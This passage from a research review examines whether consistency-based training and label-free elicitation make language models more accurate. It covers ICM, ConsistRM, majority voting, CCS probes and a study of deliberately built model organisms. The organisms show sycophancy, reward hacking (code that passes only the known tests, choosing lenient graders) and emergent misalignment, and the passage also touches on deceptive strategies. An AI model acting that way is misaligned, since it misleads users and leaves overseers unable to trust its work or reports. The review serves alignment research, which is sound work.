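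Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code, even though they confirmed the settings with Wen's team. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels climbed to about 75% and then dropped to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the blog posts it peaked at about 65% and slipped to 60%. A developer without true labels could not have known when to stop. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. (Fabien Roger, a co-author of the revised ICM paper, also worked on this study.)

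Methods much simpler than ICM did nearly as well as true labels on the same tasks. One of them asks the model for labels, repairs contradictions, puts the results into the prompt as examples, and asks again. Fine-tuning on these labels recovered 91–99% of the improvement that true labels gave. This method took minutes, while ICM took hours for 256 examples because each new label requires the model to reconsider all the earlier ones. Even examples with random labels recovered more than half of the improvement from prompting with true labels, apparently because they show the model what the task is. Matching true labels on these benchmarks is therefore fairly easy.

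The gap between training with and without true labels widened with more data. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained roughly another ten points. The label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues think that a model learns new things from large labelled datasets, whereas these methods can only draw out what it already knows. They did not run ICM at this scale.

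Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, then made the tasks less convenient. They used repeated prompting as a cheaper stand-in for ICM, along with several methods that read the model's activations. None was reliable:

- **A distracting feature.** When the prompt for a maths problem mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.
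- **Lopsided data.** When 99% or more of the training examples were safe computer commands, no label-free method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time.
- **Questions without an answer.** The methods were about as confident in labelling political opinions true or false as in labelling maths solutions.

The political result is the most worrying for reward models. Labels that follow political leaning predict one another very well and need not break any logical rule, so U would be high. A reward model trained on them would reward an assistant for its politics. The last result matters for projects such as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), which applies ICM to three moral benchmarks because people disagree about the correct labels. A confident label on those benchmarks may only mean that the model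 favors one side of the disagreement.

### A judge that agrees with its earlier verdicts

ICM finishes labelling before it trains the final model, but ConsistRM, a method from Liang and colleagues at Baidu, updates the labels during reinforcement learning. It trains a judge that writes a critique of two responses and then gives a verdict, +1 for one response and −1 for the other.

For each pair, the judge produces eight critiques and verdicts. The pseudo-label is the sign of

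average of the current verdicts + average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels

Suppose the verdicts tied on the first pass through the data, giving a pseudo-label of 0, and favoured the second response on the next pass, giving +1. On the third pass, five of eight verdicts favour the first response. The current average is −0.25 and the historical average is +0.5, so the label stays at +1. A plain majority vote would have switched it to −1. Including the historical average makes it harder for a temporary swing in the model's verdicts to reinforce itself.

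A verdict gets +1 if it matches the pseudo-label and −1 if it contradicts it. If the two averages cancel, no verdict gets a reward. A matching verdict gets an extra 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar in meaning to the rest, as measured by a separate model. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on five benchmarks, in percent. JudgeBench counts only verdicts that are right in both orders.

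| Training | RewardBench | PPE | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 54.3 | 70.9 |
| Fine-tuning on human labels | 82.7 | 65.0 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 51.7 | 70.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 85.4 | 65.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 55.4 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on majority votes | 85.3 | 65.0 | 77.4 | 74.2 | 56.8 | 71.7 |
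| ConsistRM | 85.6 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 56.9 | 73.5 |

Across four base models, ConsistRM beat reinforcement learning on human labels by 1.0 to 1.6 points. The lead is small and the scores come without margins of error, but even matching human labels would be useful. The memory of earlier labels mattered most. Removing it dropped the average to 70.4%, slightly below the untrained judge, while removing the reward for similar critiques lowered it by only 1.3 points.

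Liang and colleagues say that the method needs no human annotation, but they used human labels to choose the training data. They started with HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, and dropped every pair on which the model matched the human label in all eight attempts. A developer without labels could instead drop every pair on which the model gave the same verdict all eight times, but that would also discard the pairs it got wrong every time.

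Wrong pseudo-labels did little damage. When Liang and colleagues used the human labels to remove them, the average went from 73.5% to 73.3%. By late in training, wrong pseudo-labels made up only about 9.5% of the data. Wilson and colleagues' finding that unrelated errors cancel across a batch may also help explain the small effect.

### Using consistency to clean human labels

A developer who has human preference labels can use consistency to weight each label by how much to trust it. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) adds such weights to direct preference optimisation (DPO).

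If 90% of careful raters would prefer response A to response B, but 30% of all labels get flipped by accident, the share of labels favouring A drops to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Ordinary DPO would then learn a reward gap of log(0.66/0.34) = 0.66 instead of the correct log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Giving labels that favour A 4.6 times the weight of those that favour B would correct this, since log 4.6 is about 1.5, the difference between the two gaps.

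Nobody knows the 90% in advance, so a small network learns the weights. At each step, the method makes a trial DPO update with the current weights. It then translates a batch of prompts into Chinese and back into English, keeping the two responses to each prompt unchanged. If the trial model gives one response at least a 60% chance of being better under the original prompt, that preference becomes the pseudo-label for the reworded prompt. The method adjusts the weights so that the update would bring the model closer to these pseudo-labels, and then makes the real update. The DPO loss still uses the human labels, but the method doesn't use them to evaluate the weights.

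Qu and colleagues randomly flipped some labels in a summary dataset and a dialogue dataset, then trained Llama 2 7B on each. GPT-5.1 compared the trained models' responses with those of models trained with ordinary DPO. The table also shows results for Dr.DPO, an existing method for noisy labels.

| Dataset and share of labels flipped | Wins over DPO, new method | Wins over DPO, Dr.DPO | Mean weight, intact labels | Mean weight, flipped labels |
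|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Summaries, 30% | 61.1% | 60.9% | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Summaries, 40% | 61.1% | 49.6% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Dialogues, 20% | 65.1% | 60.5% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Dialogues, 30% | 74.0% | 60.6% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Dialogues, 40% | 40.6% | 39.9% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The 40.6% win rate in the last row is still a good result, because ties are common and the new method lost only about 17% of those comparisons. But the weights in that row hardly distinguish flipped labels from intact ones. In four of the six settings, the method won more often than a version that learned its weights from a set of clean human labels.

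Random flips are the easiest errors to find because they conflict with the pattern the other labels share. If raters consistently favour flattering answers, the model will probably favour them under the back-translated prompt too, so the method is unlikely to reduce the weight of those labels. A test on the original labels, without added flips, would show how much the method helps with raters' real errors, but Qu and colleagues did not report one.

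### Whether small sets of questions are enough

All these methods check agreement within small groups: two orders of a pair, several answers to one problem, or two wordings of a prompt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists as an open question whether consistency over any fixed-size subset of problems is sufficient for consistency overall.

A judge can pass the swap test on every pair and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it has compared every possible pair, checking all groups of three is enough to find any inconsistency of this kind, because the responses in any longer cycle include three that form a cycle themselves. If it has compared only some pairs, a longer cycle may not include a cycle of three. For example, suppose twenty responses are arranged in a ring, and the judge compares only neighbours and prefers each response to the next.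 The twenty verdicts are inconsistent, but any nineteen of them are consistent.

The Institute asks whether a model trained on small groups of questions might become consistent far beyond them, which has to be tested empirically. Finding the relevant questions may be harder. A comparison can obviously be checked against its reverse, but advice on designing an experiment could conflict with the model's answers to many questions about statistics, chemistry or cost, and nobody has a list of those questions. The Institute expects that the model will have to find them itself. It suggests using active learning, in which a system chooses its own training examples, and games in which one model looks for contradictions in another's answers.

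## Why a stable answer can still be wrong

A model that answers a question consistently may be right every time or wrong every time, so its consistency puts no upper limit on its error rate. Contradictions do put a lower limit on it, because at least one of the contradictory answers must be wrong.

### What a disagreement proves

Take two versions of a question that have the same correct answer. If the model answers them differently, it can be right at most once. Over N questions it gives 2N answers, and if it disagrees with itself on a fraction d of the questions, at least dN of those answers are wrong. Its average error rate is therefore at least

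dN / 2N = d/2

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in two wordings, and contradicts itself on 12. At least 12 of its 200 answers are wrong, an error rate of 6%. It may also have answered the other 88 questions wrong in both wordings. If every question has two possible answers, each contradiction includes exactly one right answer, so the error rate is between 6% and 94%. With more than two possible answers, both sides of a contradiction can be wrong, so the error rate could be as high as 100%.

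Asking a question in more wordings can raise the minimum number of answers that must be wrong, because only one group of matching answers can be right. If ten wordings produce one answer seven times and another three times, at least three answers are wrong. If they produce ten different answers, at least nine are wrong.

Consistency training pushes d towards zero, and the minimum falls with it whether or not the model improves. In the example with two possible answers, settling all 12 contradictions correctly would lower the error rate by six points, and settling them all wrongly would raise it by six. Either way, the disagreement rate would be zero. A developer who has trained on a transformation therefore learns much less from testing with it, and needs to hold back some other transformations to find errors.

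### Finding errors without an answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used contradictions to find errors in tasks where nobody can check an answer on its own. One test used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). People don't know the right rating, but they know that rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning.

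Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The earlier reasoning also applies to numbers, so if two ratings should be equal but differ by g, at least one is off by g/2 or more.

Other checks used different rules, one being that playing the best move should leave a position's rating about the same. But in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, recommended a move, and put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find inconsistent positions turned up to nine times more failures than random sampling, so a program can score well on random positions and still fail on many others.

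The same approach works when the answers should differ in a known way. A team has to get through the group stage to win the World Cup, so its chance of getting through must be at least as high as its chance of winning. GPT-4 broke a similar rule when it forecast that some sporting records would get worse in later years. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes granted a suspect bail only after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's criminal record. Both models are old now, but the checks would work on any model.

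Fluri and colleagues mainly chose rules without exceptions, so that every violation is a real error. However, such rules find fewer errors.

### What a majority vote adds

Majority voting relies on a result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them. With five wordings, each right with probability p, the chance that at least three are right is

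10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.7, the majority of the five wordings is right with probability 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or 84%. At p = 0.4 it is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single wording. With many possible answers, a correct answer that appears 40% of the time can still win if the wrong answers are spread over several alternatives. If the five wordings always succeed or fail together, the majority is right exactly as often as a single wording.

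Most cases lie in between. Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two voters, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. N voters are then worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five wordings with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.3 votes. At a correlation of 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, a thousand voters are worth about ten, and no number of extra voters gets past that. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 between repeated calls for trading signals, which made three calls worth 1.03. The majority was right 59.9% of the time. Independent calls of the same accuracy would have given 64.9%, which implies that a single call was right about 60% of the time.

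A model tends to make the same mistakes across different wordings of a question because it answers them all with the same parameters, trained on the same text. If it misreads one wording, it may answer correctly when the question is reworded. But if it has learned that the atmosphere is mostly oxygen, it will repeat that mistake for every faithful paraphrase. If a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly in every wording and the other 30 incorrectly in every wording, a vote across the wordings will be 70% accurate, the same as each wording alone.

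On a single question, voting makes the most common answer even more common, and that answer may be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested voting on 198 hard science problems with two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for the other, by as much as 47 points. Their average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because a few large gains outweighed the many losses.

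Varying a model's instructions to make its votes more independent does not necessarily help it solve more problems. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested one model on 50 olympiad-level maths problems, using the usual instructions and three new strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. Eight attempts with the usual instructions solved 39.3 problems on average, and mixtures of the four approaches solved between 38 and 40. The new strategies solved 36 to 39 when used alone, so lower accuracy may have cancelled any gain in independence.

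Nitarach's explanation is that the errors were already uncorrelated, but the correlation estimates don't support it. The formula used to calculate them gives −1/(N − 1) for any N attempts that include both right and wrong answers, whatever the true correlation is.

Different models share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model scored 90.5%. A majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families are worth about two independent votes.

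### When consistency provably helps

Despite all this, training on a model's own answers can make it more accurate than those answers were. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that this happens under certain conditions. Training must fit the pseudo-labels and also keep the model's output the same under transformations. A class is the set of all inputs with the same correct label, such as all photographs of cats, and two inputs are neighbours if transformations can turn them into the same thing, or nearly so. In plain terms, the proof needs three conditions:

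- **Mostly right pseudo-labels.** Fewer than a third are wrong in every class.
- **Expansion.** Take any group of inputs from one class that is no bigger than the class's share of mistakes allows. The group and its neighbours in the class together make up more than three times the original group.
- **Separation.** Transformations almost never turn an input into one with a different correct label.

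Write c for the expansion factor, which the proof caps at one divided by the error rate of the worst class, and μ for the share of inputs that violate separation. The trained model's error rate is then at most

2/(c − 1) × (error rate of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

If 15% of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong, c is 5, and μ is 1%, the limit is 7.5% + 2.5% = 10%. If c is 3, the first term equals the original error rate, so the proof does not guarantee any improvement.

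When c is 5, a group of 15 mistakes and its neighbours together contain at least 75 examples. If those 15 are the only mistakes in the class, at least 60 neighbours have correct pseudo-labels. A model that treats neighbours alike can't keep the 15 mistakes without also getting those 60 wrong. Training therefore corrects the 15, because that conflicts with far fewer pseudo-labels.

Wei and colleagues consider expansion realistic for real data, "particularly in vision". They searched the output of an image generator and found correctly classified pictures close to misclassified ones. With factual questions, however, paraphrasing connects the wordings of a question only to each other. If a false belief makes the model get every wording wrong, those mistakes have no neighbours outside their own group, so the group's expansion factor is 1 and no correct answer is connected to it.

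One could treat each question as its own class. The proof would then require more than two-thirds of each question's wordings to have the right pseudo-label, in which case a simple vote would already find the answer.

The other conditions can also fail. In the WiC experiment, nearly all the examples in one class probably had the wrong pseudo-label. Translating a medical question can break separation if the guidelines differ between countries. These failures remove the guarantee, but training may still help. On HellaSwag, Qwen improved greatly even though its majority answers were poor, perhaps because what a network learns from one question also affects its answers to questions that no transformation connects to the first.

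### Errors that survive resampling

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer every time, using one wording per question. The researchers took each model's most probable answer and sampled 15 more. If the answer was wrong and all the samples meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with model size.

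Detectors that look for disagreement fail when a model repeats the same wrong answer. One common detector samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 88% of the time when the errors varied, but only 46% of the time when the model repeated them. Guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on the model's activations, with correct answers as labels, did better but was also less accurate on repeated errors.

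A second model helped, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. The 87% from the Colombian law questions is higher partly because it counts only cases where all the models being compared were wrong, whereas here the larger model could also answer correctly. The questions here were also open-ended, so there were more ways to be wrong.

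Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, comes closer to testing different wordings. In a graduate course, 53 students each wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers per question, 265,000 in all. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried it, whatever prompt they had written. (On average, only two or three students tried each question.)

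The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often than GPT-4.1 but was slightly more accurate, at 52% against 48%. Ding could not establish which versions of the models the students had used, but in a rerun with known versions on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more often and was no more accurate. Still, in every combination of model and test, answers with more agreement were more likely to be right, though the link was weak to moderate.

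Part of this agreement depended on the order of the options. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a check by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Reordering the options reveals a preference for a position, which repeating the same prompt would never do. Transformations therefore have an advantage over resampling, but only for errors that the transformation disturbs.

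Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes errors more uniform. Qwen3 models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning, so the test compared the two modes with the same parameters. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the agreement rate among the wrong answers. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model's rate on GPQA Diamond rose from 0.65 to 0.77.

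Reasoning also made the models wrong less often: the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. But the remaining errors were harder to correct by majority vote. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help either, since none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain majority vote.

The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of these and surely make fewer errors on the same questions. But the studies give no reason to expect the remaining errors to become less stable, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. A self-consistent error is the worst kind of target for consistency training, because the model repeats it in every sample and perhaps for every wording of the question.

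### Looking for truth inside the model

If a model's answers can be stable and wrong, perhaps its activations hold something better. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model knows with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses the rule that a statement and its negation should get opposite verdicts. CCS leaves the model unchanged and trains only a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations:

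1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, x⁺ and x⁻, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations at the end of each text. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
3. Train the probe to turn the activations into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for x⁺ and p⁻ for x⁻.

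The loss for each question has two parts:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own, it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, which is a form of collapse. The confidence term prevents this by requiring one of the probabilities to be near zero. If p⁺ is 0.8 and p⁻ is 0.3, the loss is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The loss is 0.25 if both are 0.5, and zero if one is 1 and the other is 0.

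Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and CCS's accuracy varied about half as much between prompts as this method's did. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. This suggested that the activations still held the right answer when the output was wrong.

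The loss doesn't determine which verdict means "true". A probe that gets every question backwards still gives opposite verdicts within each pair and can reach a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever reading was more accurate, which requires labels, though they also describe a way to choose without labels in principle. Similarly, in Wei and colleagues' theory, their method without pseudo-labels can sort inputs into the right groups but can't determine which label each group should get.

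### Other features that satisfy the same rule

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the problem goes much further than a reversed label. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of a question, with the value 1 or 0. Define a probe by

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

A probe could base its answers on whether the question has an even number of letters. For "Are cats mammals?", which has 14, it gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". The two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, sum to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence term is zero as well. The probe gets a perfect score even though its answer doesn't depend on whether cats are mammals.

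The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. The loss is no lower for a probe that tracks the true answer, so the result depends on which feature is easiest to find in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added a randomly chosen word, either "banana" or "shed", to each prompt and trained probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many CCS probes instead identified the added word every time.

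A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt. In another test, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half the CCS probes matched Alice's answers on new texts about companies, and these probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

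The consistency rule may not have contributed much to the original results either. A standard technique made similar predictions to CCS without using any consistency loss. It finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most. According to an earlier analysis that Farquhar and colleagues cite, this technique was 97–98% as effective as CCS.

Truth satisfies many rules of logic besides negation, and adding these rules would exclude most words like "banana". The extra rules might still pick out Alice's views, because a coherent set of beliefs satisfies the rules of logic even if it is false. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps to predict what those people write. Burns had argued that so few features would pass that someone could check them one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, since a model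 might represent every political group, superstition and famous person it has read about.

Pres and colleagues are more hopeful about training the whole model. They argue that a deceptive strategy becomes harder to keep up as the consistency checks cover more kinds of input, though they accept that consistent behaviour alone does not guarantee honesty. Their argument is plausible for a model whose deception produces contradictions, but it barely applies to one whose false answers are consistent with each other.

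Later work mostly supports the critics. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also notes that any yes-or-no variable should have the consistency that CCS looks for, and finds that CCS training doesn't reliably reach a good solution on every dataset. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) started with CCS probes that classified at least 90% of general factual questions correctly in an empty conversation. After longer conversations, the same probes often did worse than chance on those questions. Wen and colleagues found CCS less accurate than Internal Coherence Maximization, by 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 15 on Alpaca.

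Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They combined many label-free probes, in the hope that some tracked the truth, and they added a few easy questions with known answers. Both helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time using the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, but only 67% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model. The 87% was better than any label-free method achieved when almost all the training examples were safe. They warn that label-free methods can fail without anyone noticing, because people would use them mainly on tasks where nobody has the correct answers to check.

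## When consistency training strengthens a fault

A model's bad habits can be as stable as its false beliefs. If a model agrees with users however they phrase a claim, its answers already match, so consistency training doesn't push it to change. David Demitri Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens to such habits in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (listed by ICML as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*). They deliberately gave models a fault, applied consistency training, and compared how often the fault appeared before and after.

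### Four faults and seven methods

Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained-in fault a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Africa and Mani trained four faults, one at a time, into five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each combination. They did the same with two 70-billion-parameter models, using one seed, which brought the total to 108 organisms.

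- **Sycophancy.** In about 20 training examples, a user gives the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The user is always right in training and wrong in the test. The fault rate is the share of test replies in which the model agrees anyway.
- **Reward hacking.** The model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. It might write code that works only on the known test cases, or choose the most lenient grader.
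- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on narrow bad examples, here risky financial advice, makes the model behave badly in general. GPT-4o rated answers to 56 open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and anything below 30 counted as misaligned.
- **Spurious correlation.** In the training set of restaurant reviews, those that mention "ambiance" are positive and the rest are negative. The test reviews break this pattern, and the fault rate is the share on which the model still follows it.

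Before consistency training, the average rates were 77.6% for sycophancy, 76.1% for reward hacking, 40.3% for spurious correlation and 18.0% for emergent misalignment.

Two of the seven methods were BCT and ACT, which compare a plain prompt with a cued one. The other five turn the model's own answers into new training data:

- **Self-confidence** samples three answers and keeps the one whose tokens have the highest average log-probability.
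- **Diverse decoding** produces three answers by different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- **Multi-view consistency** asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and an answer in a structured data format. It keeps the plain answer if at least one of the others agrees with it.
- **Self-refinement** has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- **Self-rewarding** has the model score its own answer from 0 to 5, then trains it on the score and the answer together.

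Only multi-view consistency compares answers to different versions of a prompt, so the results for the other four are weaker evidence about consistency training in the sense used here. In a control called greedy self-training, the model writes one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and then trains on that answer without scoring, selection or revision.

The paper reports a total of 602 runs, but the counts in its significance tests add up to 682. The smaller figure seems to include only half of the 160 runs with BCT and ACT.

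### Which faults grew

The table gives the average change in each fault rate, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. The percentage in brackets is the share of runs in which the fault became less common. The first two rows come from the paper's table of BCT and ACT results, and the rest from its comparison with greedy self-training. Some averages differ elsewhere in the paper, such as one passage that gives −21.5 for diverse decoding on reward hacking.

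| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −55.2 (100%) | −17.2 (95%) | +9.5 (30%) | +18.8 (10%) |
| BCT | −48.5 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) | −13.2 (70%) | +10.0 (35%) |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 (44%) | 0.0 (45%) | +2.2 (28%) | +4.2 (12%) |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 (80%) | +0.2 (38%) | −3.9 (61%) | −1.7 (42%) |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 (44%) | −1.4 (74%) | +2.5 (36%) | +4.2 (20%) |
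| Self-refinement | −11.6 (80%) | −5.3 (76%) | +0.1 (48%) | +7.8 (24%) |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 (40%) | −1.9 (68%) | −2.7 (60%) | +6.0 (24%) |
| Greedy self-training (control) | −7.1 (70%) | −0.8 (80%) | +1.2 (40%) | −0.7 (30%) |

ACT reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 19 of 20, but it reduced sycophancy in only 2. BCT had similar effects, although its increase in sycophancy could be due to chance. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, while emergent misalignment fell in 72% and reward hacking in 63%. Spurious correlation fell in half the runs, so it showed no overall trend.

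The large reductions from BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models. The models averaged 25.7% on MMLU after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, where guessing gives 25%. They averaged about 52% after the other methods. The paper's breakdown of these scores by model doesn't match its breakdown by method, so the size of the loss is uncertain. A model that can no longer write working code will fail a programming task without cheating, which counts as less reward hacking. The sycophancy judge had to label every reply "agreed" or "corrected", even a garbled one. The emergent misalignment test is less affected by this problem because it discards incoherent answers.

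### Brittle and coherent faults

Africa and Mani explain the pattern by distinguishing brittle faults, which change form or disappear when the prompt or the sampling changes, from coherent faults, which stay much the same. Training for agreement therefore tends to remove brittle faults but reinforces coherent ones.

Training a model toward its most common answer can weaken even a frequent fault if the fault takes several forms. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task 60% of the time, using three different tricks equally often, and otherwise writes the same honest solution. The honest solution is then the most common answer, at 40% against 20% for each trick. But if a model endorses a user's mistake 60% of the time, always in nearly the same words, the endorsement is the most common answer.

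The organisms' outputs fit this description. Sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, such as guessing test cases or repeating a question to inflate a count. Africa and Mani also compared the training answers that 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama gave to the same prompts. The answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's answers to several versions of a prompt.

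Multi-view consistency should be the best test of the idea, since it discards answers that change with the format. It did raise sycophancy, but it reduced reward hacking by only 2 points on average, and fewer than half the runs showed any reduction. If reward hacking disappeared because it varied between versions, this method should have reduced it much more.

### Selection or self-training?

Some of these methods choose one answer from several, which could explain the changes. Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring answer makes the fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to. Sampling more answers strengthens either effect.

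For example, suppose the fault appears in 60% of answers that score above the median and 40% of those below it, or 50% overall. The best of three answers scores above the median with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The fault rate among selected answers is therefore 0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4, or 57.5%. With more samples, the rate approaches 60%.

In practice, the score was only weakly related to whether an answer showed the fault. When the researchers sorted one 70-billion-parameter model's answers into ten bands by score, the rate of reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56%. Rates varied similarly little for most other combinations of method and fault, so selection could have shifted them by only a few points. Tests with one to 16 candidates also suggested that selection had little effect. Self-rewarding reduced reward hacking most with a single candidate, and not at all with eight.

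The greedy control reduced reward hacking in 14 of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 16, about as often as most of the methods that score or revise answers, so Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the text the model trains on, which happens even without selection among its answers. Replacing some of the training answers with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama without the fault reduced reward hacking further, while answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model weakened the effect.

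They do attribute the rise in sycophancy to scoring and selection, because the control lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points on average while four of the five methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. The evidence for this is weaker. Self-refinement and self-rewarding caused the largest increases, yet as described, each starts from a single answer and has nothing to select. In direct comparisons with the control, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more (p = 0.042), and that result would not be significant after correcting for testing five methods. The control reduced sycophancy in only six of 20 runs, and it also differed from most methods in how it sampled answers.

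Choosing answers with an outside reward model didn't solve the problem. The researchers used a publicly available reward model to pick the best of several answers from each organism, then trained the organism on the chosen answers. Sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs, though the average increase was just 1.5 points. So a reward model does not necessarily prevent sycophancy from growing when all the answers come from an already sycophantic model.

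### Whether the plain answers are sound

BCT and ACT pull a model's behaviour on cued prompts towards its behaviour on plain ones, so they help only if the plain behaviour is better. If a model gives reckless advice in 5% of its replies to plain prompts and 40% of its replies to cued ones, training it to copy the plain replies removes most of the reckless advice from the cued ones. If the rates are instead 80% on plain prompts and 60% on cued ones, the same training makes the cued replies worse.

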